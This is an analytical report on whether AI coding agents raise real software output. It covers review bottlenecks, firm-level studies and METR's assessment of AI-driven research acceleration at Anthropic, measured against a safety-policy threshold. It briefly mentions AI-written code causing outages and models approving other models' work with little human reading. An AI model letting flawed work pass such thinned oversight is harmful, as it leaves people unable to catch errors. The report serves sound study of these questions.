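Without review, the probability is p₀. Review lowers it quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate κ (kappa) that depends on the reviewer's skill. The probability never falls below p∞, because some errors survive however long the review lasts.

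In the four-hour example, cutting an hour of checking would save the team time as long as fewer than about 63% of changes needed rework. Rather careless checking looks sensible here only because the calculation counts the team's hours but not the harm failures cause customers.

Trials of task time measure only part of the time spent on checking, rework and waiting for review. METR's early 2025 trial left out the reviewer's time, and nobody tracked the code over the following months to see how much work it took to repair.

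### Finished work at 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines how much of the gain from AI coding tools survives inside a company. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software companies use to track their engineering teams' work, from lines of code to completed projects. The August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 and draws on 300 million recorded events, such as code changes, issue updates and meetings.

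The companies adopted AI at different times, so the two Harvard economists could use difference-in-differences. They argue that early and late adopters are comparable because legal approval, security checks and small pilots take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. This is reasonable, though a company that approves new tools quickly may well do other things quickly too.

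A company counts as an adopter even if many of its programmers never open the tool, so the estimates average over users and non-users. They probably understate the effect on someone who uses AI every day.

AI assistants (autocomplete and chat) raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant.

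Chen and Stratton measured finished work using data from Jira, a program teams use to track issues. They counted resolved issues, which are complete once the code is in production, and resolved "epics", which are whole projects or features. Companies with agents resolved slightly more of both, but neither increase was statistically significant. The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%.

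The companies might have been finishing a similar number of bigger issues. Chen and Stratton checked this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed. So bigger issues probably don't explain the result. The check doesn't measure whether the work was done better, for example with more thorough tests.

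Employment did not change significantly either. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a company's total workforce, as counted on LinkedIn. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

### Did the gain disappear?

Some news coverage included claims that do not follow from the paper's results. The German technology site WinFuture ran the headline *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026), which means that programming AI produces more code but not more software. The article's summary adds that developers ultimately save no time.

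An effect is "not significant" when the data can't distinguish it from zero, but it may still exist. The August estimates are consistent with a company that used to finish 100 issues a month finishing 100, 105 or nearly 112 with agents. At 112, finished work would have risen about half as much as pull requests, which rose 23%, and most companies would welcome that gain. The August results do support the conclusion that finished work rose much less than the amount of code.

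The claim about time has even less evidence, because Chen and Stratton didn't time anybody's tasks. A programmer who writes a feature in half the time and spends the rest of the day reviewing other people's code has saved time on coding, whether or not the number of resolved issues changes.

A revised version from 14 November covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies and adds data up to August 2026 (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). It shows a 13.7% increase in resolved issues after the adoption of agents. This result is borderline statistically significant and is above the top of the range estimated in the August version. The Japanese columnist 山下 (2026) reports in *ITエンジニア雇用、2031年に最大76%減の試算* that completed epics are up 18.0%.

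| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Issues resolved | not significant | +14%, borderline |
| Epics resolved | not significant | +18% |

The November figures describe companies twelve months after adoption. The effect may have grown because the agents improved or because people learned to use them, but the set of companies also changed, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure only progress over the five months. The 14% estimate also doesn't establish that agents raise output by that much, because it is on the borderline of statistical significance and consistent with a much smaller effect.

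In both versions, much of the extra code doesn't turn into finished work. In the November figures, the rise in resolved issues is a little under 40% of the rise in pull requests. For assistants, pull requests rose 20.9% in the revision, while resolved issues barely changed, falling 1.5%.

### Longer reviews and more corrections

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. The detailed August figures appear in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, and match the direction of the paper's own summary. After companies adopted agents, the average review took 49% longer and drew 35% more comments. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%.

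According to the November version, a pull request took an average of 3.56 days from submission to approval before adoption, and 56% longer, or about two more days, a year after adoption. Authors waited 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review took 59% longer. The whole coding stage of the bookshop's receipts also took two days, so if an agent had written that code instantly, a delay of this size would have cancelled the entire saving in lead time.

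More code alone would make the queue longer, but it wouldn't obviously make reviewers ask for changes more often. The pull requests had not become significantly larger either. This suggests that the drafts were worse when they reached review, which is consistent with Chen and Stratton's model, where AI changes both the quantity and the quality of code. If poorer drafts are the main cause, improving them would address the problem more directly than adding reviewers.

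However, reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said that AI-generated commits had caused outages at the engineer's company, which then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. The only senior engineer who could approve changes on the junior engineer's project looked at the work about once a week. A rule like this makes reviews take longer even if the code is no worse than before. The junior engineer was one of 21 people interviewed, so it is unclear how common such rules are.

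The share of workers who review code rose 14%, according to Pipeline Mag. But most people can't review most code, and in the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who had worked with that body of code before. A company can hire a reviewer in a month or two, but the new reviewer may need much longer to learn why the code is written the way it is.

The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, so Woodruff withdrew a claim from two days earlier that most teams with AI approve code without really reading it. At the typical company in this sample, reviewers seem to have caught the additional mistakes, though reviews became slower. Woodruff adds that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports in Jira are a poor substitute for a count of outages.

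When Jellyfish announced the paper's first version, which covered about 100,000 engineers, it wrote that pull requests were moving through the process faster and cycle times were shrinking. The later results for agents suggest the opposite. The difference may be because fewer companies used agents at the time of the announcement.

Code also took longer to integrate in open-source projects that used the autocomplete version of Copilot. Song, Agarwal and Wen estimated in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) that projects received about 6% more code, partly because more people took part. But coordination time, the time needed to discuss the code and agree on merging it, rose by about 8%. This increase was larger for occasional contributors than for the core team, who know the project better. These effects are much smaller than those of agents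 in companies, as expected from a tool that only completes lines.

### Why a little more work means a much longer wait

A team can have enough reviewers for its average workload and still have a queue, because pull requests arrive unevenly and some take far longer to review than others. Reviewers who are free on Tuesday can't use that time to review pull requests that arrive on Thursday.

Suppose a reviewer can get through five pull requests a day on average, and four arrive. They arrive at random moments, and review times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short reviews and a few long ones. The average wait before a review starts is:

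wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

Here λ (lambda) is the number arriving per day and μ (mu) is the number the reviewer can handle per day. With λ = 4 and μ = 5, the wait is 4 / (5 × (5 − 4)), or 0.8 days.

Pull requests now arrive 15% faster, at 4.6 a day. The reviewer can still handle all of them, but the wait has nearly tripled, to 4.6 / (5 × 0.4), or 2.3 days. By Little's law, the number waiting has more than tripled, from 3.2 to 10.6. The wait has grown so much because the reviewer's spare capacity has fallen from 1 pull request a day to 0.4, so clearing a backlog after each busy spell takes much longer.

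Longer reviews also lengthen the wait. If four pull requests still arrive each day but each takes 15% longer to review, the average wait is about 2.6 days. If both increases happen at once, the reviewer can't keep up, and the queue grows until something changes. Chen and Stratton found both increases at the same time.

The formula would predict a wait of more than 12 days for this reviewer after a 23% rise in pull requests. Companies in the August data saw nothing like that, perhaps partly because most teams had more slack to begin with. For a reviewer who starts with only two pull requests a day, a 23% rise lengthens the wait by about 45%, to less than a fifth of a day. The formula also doesn't account for how people react to a queue, such as by bringing in more reviewers, holding off on new pull requests, or approving things without reading them closely.

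### How rare, long repairs can outweigh a lower average

The general version of the formula holds for any distribution of working times, provided that tasks arrive at random. Bartolucci and Vivo build their argument on it:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here m is the average time per task, ρ (rho) is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c² measures how much task times vary, calculated as their variance divided by the square of their average. If task times are exponentially distributed, c² is 1, so the middle factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

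An AI tool can lower m and raise c² at the same time. Most drafts pass after a quick check, but occasionally an error gets through and later needs a long repair, while everything else waits. If c² rises enough, the average task takes less work but waits longer. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the "variance wedge".

To illustrate this with the four-hour change, suppose a small team works on one task at a time and receives six tasks at random moments in each 40-hour week. Each task takes exactly four hours by hand, or two hours plus any repair with AI. The second and third rows have the same expected rework, 0.9 hours per task.

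| | Average work per task | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| With AI, 30% need a 3-hour repair | 2.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| With AI, 3% need a 30-hour repair | 2.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

When repairs are frequent but short, AI cuts the average wait by more than half. When they are rare but long, tasks wait about 50% longer than they did by hand, even though the team spends 28% less time working on the average task. In that case, tasks take an average of 7.5 hours from arrival to completion, compared with 7.0 by hand. The average working time per task is the same in both AI cases, so a manager who looked only at that figure could not tell them apart.

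Whether AI shortens the wait depends on how busy the team is. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, but the times vary much more with AI. Tasks wait longer with AI when the workload is below about 76% of what the team could handle by hand. Above that level, a team working by hand is so close to overload that the modest saving in average time outweighs the extra variation, and AI shortens the wait.

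This result is theoretical and uses invented numbers. Nobody has measured the distribution of repair times for AI-written code well enough to tell which row of the table describes a real team. The model also treats the whole team as a single server, while a real team could give a 30-hour repair to one person and let the others carry on. Still, the result is a reason to record how long the worst repairs take as well as the average.

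### When reviewers read less

A reviewer with a long queue has a reason to check less, because each hour spent on one draft delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that a draft deserves a check only if the probability of an error exceeds θ/(κK). Here κ is again the reviewer's skill, K is the loss if an error gets through, and θ (theta) is the loss from the delay that an hour of review causes. As the queue grows, θ rises, and so does the threshold.

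In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, which makes the team busier and raises the probability of error at which a draft gets checked from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of containing an error would have been checked before, but now it goes straight through. Checking fewer drafts is a sensible response to a queue, so this can happen even when reviewers aren't lazy or too trusting. But it lets more errors through just when there are more of them.

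Something similar seems to have happened at a business-software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the study of Cursor in open-source projects, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company reached it in the tenth month, but the study links a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to each developer's own use of AI.

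The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still got an approval without a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

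Despite this, the share of changes that the company later undid stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after merging. The lost human reviews may have been ones that rarely found problems. But both measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody reads the code carefully, problems may go unnoticed for some time, and a team may prefer to write a new fix rather than undo a change that others have already built on.

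*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks code review in open-source projects for AI research and development, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers in these projects also wrote fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines of code. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by another person, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI.

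That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it comes from a few people who submit a lot. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30%. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems, or that people now fix problems with their own agent before anyone else looks at the code.

Companies that sell tools for reviewing or tracking code report much larger changes. *Agentic Code Review* quotes several of their figures, including a 441.5% rise in median review length and a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without review, but warns that these vendors have an interest in how the problem looks. The first figure is several times larger than Chen and Stratton's. The second is the increase in the number or share of pull requests merged without review, not the percentage that go unreviewed.

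There is evidence that review is slower and more demanding in Chen and Stratton's companies and less thorough elsewhere. Both are responses to the same queue of code awaiting review. The response probably depends on a company's rules. Code waits if a named senior engineer has to approve every change, but it goes through if an automated check or an approval without comments is enough.

### What people do with the time they save

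In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton estimate that after engineers adopted agents, the labour devoted to coding fell by 22.7% and the labour devoted to review rose by 43.4%. Both estimates come from their model of software production, not from hourly records of people's work. Coding had taken up only 30% to 40% of engineers' time, so the fall in coding time would be roughly three hours in a 40-hour week.

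Vella and Blincoe's survey roughly supports this, but it didn't track how particular hours moved from one activity to another. Atlassian, the company behind Jira, also surveys developers. Its 2026 results show mixed gains and growing frustration, according to *'Speeding up coding alone won't translate into business outcomes'* (Harris, 2026). The article's headline says that developers are squandering the time they save. That description is fair only if an hour is wasted unless it produces another feature.

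Jellyfish suggests that engineers may be spending the hours AI saves on testing, more careful reviews, harder problems and technical debt (old shortcuts in the code that make later changes difficult). It also suggests that companies may be using AI on minor bugs rather than important features. Jellyfish sells engineering analytics, and these are guesses that it doesn't quantify. If they are right, some of the benefit would appear later, as fewer failures or easier changes, and wouldn't show up in a count of resolved issues.

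The formula at the start of this section, G + V + pR, leaves out some benefits of review. An hour that moves from writing code to reviewing it is overhead if the review only repairs the AI's mistakes. But the team also gains something if the reviewer finds an old flaw or learns a part of the system that only one colleague understood.

### Can AI do some of the checking?

A person doesn't have to do all of the checking. An AI reviewer can look at a pull request within minutes at any hour, and better automated tests can find mistakes before a colleague has to. Either would lower V. Tests that catch more errors before the merge would also reduce later rework.

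*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, an automated review system that Meta has tried on a large scale. RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible and scores its risk. An AI model then reviews the code, and the system runs a series of fixed checks. Changes that pass can go into the product automatically, and riskier ones go to a human reviewer. The median review time was 35% shorter with RADAR than for changes that people reviewed.

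The comparison somewhat overstates RADAR's benefit, because RADAR handles the easier changes, which people would probably also have approved faster than average. The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change "by over 330%". No time can fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long. Even so, taking simple changes out of the queue shortens the wait for the rest. In the earlier example, if an automated system handled the extra 15% of pull requests, the wait for a human reviewer would fall back from 2.3 days to 0.8.

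At the company with the doubling goal, the share of pull requests with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%, and automated reviews outnumbered human ones soon after the company set the goal. Without them, the queue for human review would surely have been longer. The rate of undone changes stayed flat, which is a mildly encouraging sign of the automated reviews' quality, subject to the doubts above. But the company introduced automated review for everybody at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without it.

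Automated testing has improved as well. In CircleCI's data, the pass rate for checks on the main version of customers' code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing that version sooner when it broke, even though teams were running more checks each time. Confident Commit attributes the lack of faster delivery to the growing number of unfinished changes competing for developers' attention. Passing tests is only part of verification. A test can confirm that the receipt button produces a receipt, but if no test checks the address, somebody still has to notice when it belongs to the wrong customer.

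By March 2026, nearly 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's data had an AI review tool, but these tools had commented on only 10.8% of pull requests and written 23.3% of all review comments. People were still doing most of the reviewing, so the long reviews at these companies are weak evidence against AI review.

Chen and Stratton also used their model to project outcomes for 2031. If review stays at its present pace while coding tools keep improving, software output would rise 57.8% and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output would rise 341.4%, but companies would employ 76.2% fewer engineers because demand for software would grow more slowly than the ability to make it. 山下's column uses that employment figure in its headline. With review at its present pace, employment would fall 10.3%. The model assumes steady technical progress for five years, and the companies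 in the data have so far shown no significant change in employment. The gap between the two output figures is still a fair indication of how much output growth depends on the speed of review.

Companies also have a strong incentive to speed up review, and Woodruff worries about how they will do it. A team can shorten reviews by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or it can let one model approve another's work and set a target for the time to merge. Both approaches reduce the time to approval, but with the second, the team may not find out what it missed until months later.

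## Evidence from companies that build AI models

The companies that Chen and Stratton studied were producing 44% more lines of code a year after adopting agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a far larger rise, with the company's typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Large gains in coding are most likely to improve final results at a company like this, if they do so anywhere.

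### Eight times as much code

The amount of code merged per person at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It reached 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out.

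The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few prolific people could account for much of the rise. Anthropic also warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

In Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub records, people who adopted interactive agents changed 741% more lines of code, or about 8.4 times as many, but their releases rose by only 20%. That study gave every developer equal weight, including people who had written very little before. Anthropic's eightfold rise is similar in size but harder to dismiss, because it comes from professionals, compares total code per contributor and counts only merged code, which has already passed the company's checks.

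Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people answer such questions poorly.

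### From code to research

In a note METR published in July 2026, Kwa tried to work out from the code alone how much more research each person at Anthropic was producing. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

The simplest version divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

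Here β (beta) is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by eight but doesn't help with other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, which gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1 between code and other work. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation for other values, assuming that researchers always divide their time in the most productive way. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, the uplift U in a researcher's output and the increase M in code are:

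U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M is known to be 8, so each value of σ implies a value for g and one for U:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

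The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding and more on whatever is holding them up. They need an enormous speedup to produce eight times the code in so few hours, which frees a lot of time for the rest of their job. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a modest speedup is enough to produce the eightfold rise. The two effects cancel almost exactly only because 8 is close to the square of e, about 7.4. If the increase in code were much smaller or larger, σ would matter more.

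The estimate depends heavily on β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If coding took a third of researchers' time, the simple formula would give an uplift of 2. The 30% to 40% that Chen and Stratton report for engineers gives 1.9 to 2.3. The 11% from Microsoft's survey gives less than 1.3, but that share is probably too low for this purpose because agents also debug and test. The estimate of 2.8 could also be too low, since it would rise to 3.2 if AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive.

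### Why a strict bottleneck does not fit

Suppose code and other work are needed in fixed proportions, so that σ is zero. A researcher works 40 hours a week, half of them on code, and finishes one project. If coding becomes instant, the researcher can spend all 40 hours on the other work, which is enough for two projects, and two projects need twice the code. A researcher who used time sensibly would produce no more code than that, however fast the AI was, because there would be no thinking or experiments to go with it.

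An eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, unless people are writing code they have no use for. Kwa also argues that σ is at least 0.5. A lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast and researchers to spend less than 17% of their time on it, both of which Kwa finds implausible. Anthropic could test this judgement by publishing how its staff spend their time.

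Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated σ at only 0.25 from GitHub data. In Kwa's formulas, that value would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take up 1.5% of the week. But the two estimates could both be right, because they concern different pairs of inputs. Kwa's σ measures how well code can replace the rest of a researcher's job. For example, a researcher who can't decide between five ideas can have an agent code and run all five, so code replaces some of the thinking. In the layered production model, σ measures how well output from one layer, such as pull requests, can replace the effort of turning it into the next, such as a release. Producing five times as many pull requests doesn't replace the person who has to approve them.

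The two also cover different periods. The GitHub figure is based on roughly the first 30 weeks that individuals used a tool, while Anthropic has had well over a year to reorganize its work. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. In a test on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat site. Even so, Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now produce far more ideas than it can pursue.

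Kwa assumes that people spend their time well, and infers from the eightfold rise in lines of code that code must be fairly useful. Someone who is confident that code can't replace much else would infer from the same rise that people are writing too much of it. The number of lines isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

### What the extra lines are worth

Kwa lists three ways the true uplift could be below 2. One is that AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their pull requests had about 1.8 times as many added lines when AI was allowed (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the eightfold rise falls to 4.4 times after adjusting for length.

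Kwa's more cautious model assumes that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. It gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 for eight times the code, and 1.8 to 2.1 for 4.4 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the increase from 2.5 to 8 times should be real.

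Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as code for "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. People may also be writing code because it is fun. If so, the time they spend on it is a poor measure of its value, and the model's central assumption fails. Kwa suspects that this problem grows as the tools get faster.

Any one of these would have to be very large to bring the uplift well below 2, but their effects multiply. One colleague at METR suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is of very low value, the increase in real code is only about 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa still considers an uplift of 2.5 a reasonable central estimate and thinks the figure is probably above 2. The colleague agreed that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. That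 criticism seems fair, because the estimate depends heavily on β and on the quality of code that outsiders can't see.

### How fast are the models themselves improving?

Building a better model at Anthropic takes computing power, or compute, as well as researchers' output, because training a model and testing ideas both use it. Kwa applies a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress depends on researchers' speed to the power of 0.55 and on compute to the power of 0.45. Under this rule, a 2.8-times uplift for researchers makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5 times. Eight times the code therefore becomes 2.8 times the research and 1.8 times the progress. The gain still shrinks at each step, but far less than it did between code and releases on GitHub.

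Anthropic tracks the overall pace of research because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles that pace. In April 2026 it described the speedup as "well short of" doubling. Its August Risk Report said that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident in this because its tests no longer detected improvements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report, which put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

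On 10 November Anthropic declared in its prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written in its documentation for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast, so it would be wrong to cite it as a measurement of what current tools do.

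### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

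METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many tests of AI models into one score. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the newer rate is 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR included models that Anthropic had not released, so only insiders can see part of the rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate without the newest of these models was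 about 1.7.

When METR added models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since been catching up. It may be too low if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to the tests. The index also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on a chosen scale.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Globaia summarises a more doubtful argument by three writers, who think the scores fit a single jump just as well as a lasting acceleration. If one bigger training run caused the jump, they think the real speedup might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

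Readers can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other AI developers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. The estimate deserves some weight because METR saw the data and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted information, but it is still one group's judgement.

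### Better models are not faster deliveries

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. For this comparison, METR measured how fast models' scores rise, not how often new products come out. Neither METR nor Anthropic has published how long a new feature in one of Anthropic's apps takes to reach users, or whether that time has fallen.

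The doubling also can't be credited to faster coding alone. Anthropic listed 378 tasks that go into building a model, such as experiment design and fixing training runs that fail, and rated how much of each one Claude did. In August 2026, by Globaia's account, Claude led 26% of them, meaning it did most of the task and a person approved the result, and it fully automated none. The bottleneck argument assumes that AI speeds up only the coding, which is clearly no longer true at Anthropic. The evidence supports using AI at many stages more than it supports expecting faster coding to shorten the other stages.

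Estimates of how much faster people must work to produce the doubling are very uncertain. Greenblatt's rule implies that researchers work about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra separates the compute used to train a model from improvements in methods. If better methods alone have to double the overall pace, they must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their methods. If labour and compute matter equally in that work, labour must speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests that a labour speedup of about ten times may be needed by now, because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. These figures are for researchers under particular assumptions about compute, so they shouldn't be applied to a team that builds online shops.

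### Would other companies see the same gains?

Anthropic's staff can use new models months before customers can, and some of them help build the coding tools they use, so they have had far more practice than most of the programmers in METR's first trial. Their code is also relatively new. The company's records of merged code begin in 2021, and because output has risen so sharply, much of the code they now work on is probably recent and written by Claude. Older systems, like the projects in METR's trial, contain odd-looking lines that have to stay for reasons nobody wrote down, and a bank or an insurer will have many such lines.

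Much of the work at an AI company is also easy to score, unlike a decision about how a company's refunds should work. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The goal is fixed and a computer measures the result, so an agent can try hundreds of changes without asking anyone.

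Anthropic also has a financial interest in people believing its figures. It sells Claude Code, and Tom's Hardware noted that the figures in the June post were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as making AI that builds better AI the core of the business plan, so evidence that this is already working would appeal to investors.

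However, the company also has an incentive to report a low figure, because a high one means crossing a threshold in its own safety policy and attracting attention from regulators. In August, the private version of the Risk Report acknowledged that the speedup might exceed a factor of two, while the public version said only that it had not yet reached that level.

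## Company productivity: what studies of whole companies find

Anthropic sells what its researchers and engineers make, but at most other companies programmers are a small part of the workforce. Even a large improvement in their work therefore changes those companies' overall productivity very little. Economists who study whole companies also rarely know which companies use coding tools. Their research is fairly good evidence that AI's total effect at the average company has been small so far, but weak evidence about coding tools in particular.

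### Two ways to measure it

Labour productivity, the output or value added per worker or per hour, can rise for reasons unrelated to better work. If a bookshop buys a machine that packs parcels, each packer sends out more books. If it dismisses its support staff and pays another firm to answer the phone, its sales per employee rise although nobody works any faster. Value added per employee avoids this distortion from outsourcing because payments to the other firm are subtracted from sales, as are AI subscriptions.

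Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much a company produces from its labour and capital together. Economists often write output as:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α (alpha) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. A is TFP, which covers whatever K and L don't explain, including better methods and management, but also errors in measuring the other quantities. For small changes, growth in labour productivity equals growth in TFP plus α times the growth in capital per worker. If the bookshop's value added per worker rises 4%, its capital per worker rises 6%, and α is one third, half of the gain comes from more capital per worker and half from TFP.

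### Why engineers' gains are hard to see

If engineers are 10% of a company's staff and become 20% more productive, the company's overall productivity rises by about 2%, assuming an engineer's work is worth as much as anyone else's. If engineers earn one and a half times what their colleagues do, and pay reflects value, they account for 14% of the payroll and the gain is nearly 3%.

The calculation also assumes that all the extra work reaches customers. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study of software teams, the percentage increase in finished work was a little under 40% of the increase in pull requests. If the engineers' 20% gain shrank in the same proportion, the company would gain about 0.8%.

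A new competitor or one lost contract can easily change sales per worker by more than that. If the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 10%, about a third of companies end up more than 10 points above or below the average. Researchers would then need about 400 companies with AI and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% gain. For a 0.8% gain, they would need nearly 2,500 of each, and the two groups would have to be alike in everything else.

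The effect is easier to detect at software companies. Where engineers make up 40% of the staff, the same 20% improvement raises company productivity by 8%, or by about 3% if most of the improvement is lost before release.

### The main studies

Studies of AI's effect on companies use different kinds of data. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that asked executives how AI had affected their own firms. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses the accounts of European companies, and *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US census data on manufacturing.

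| | Sample | AI covered | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
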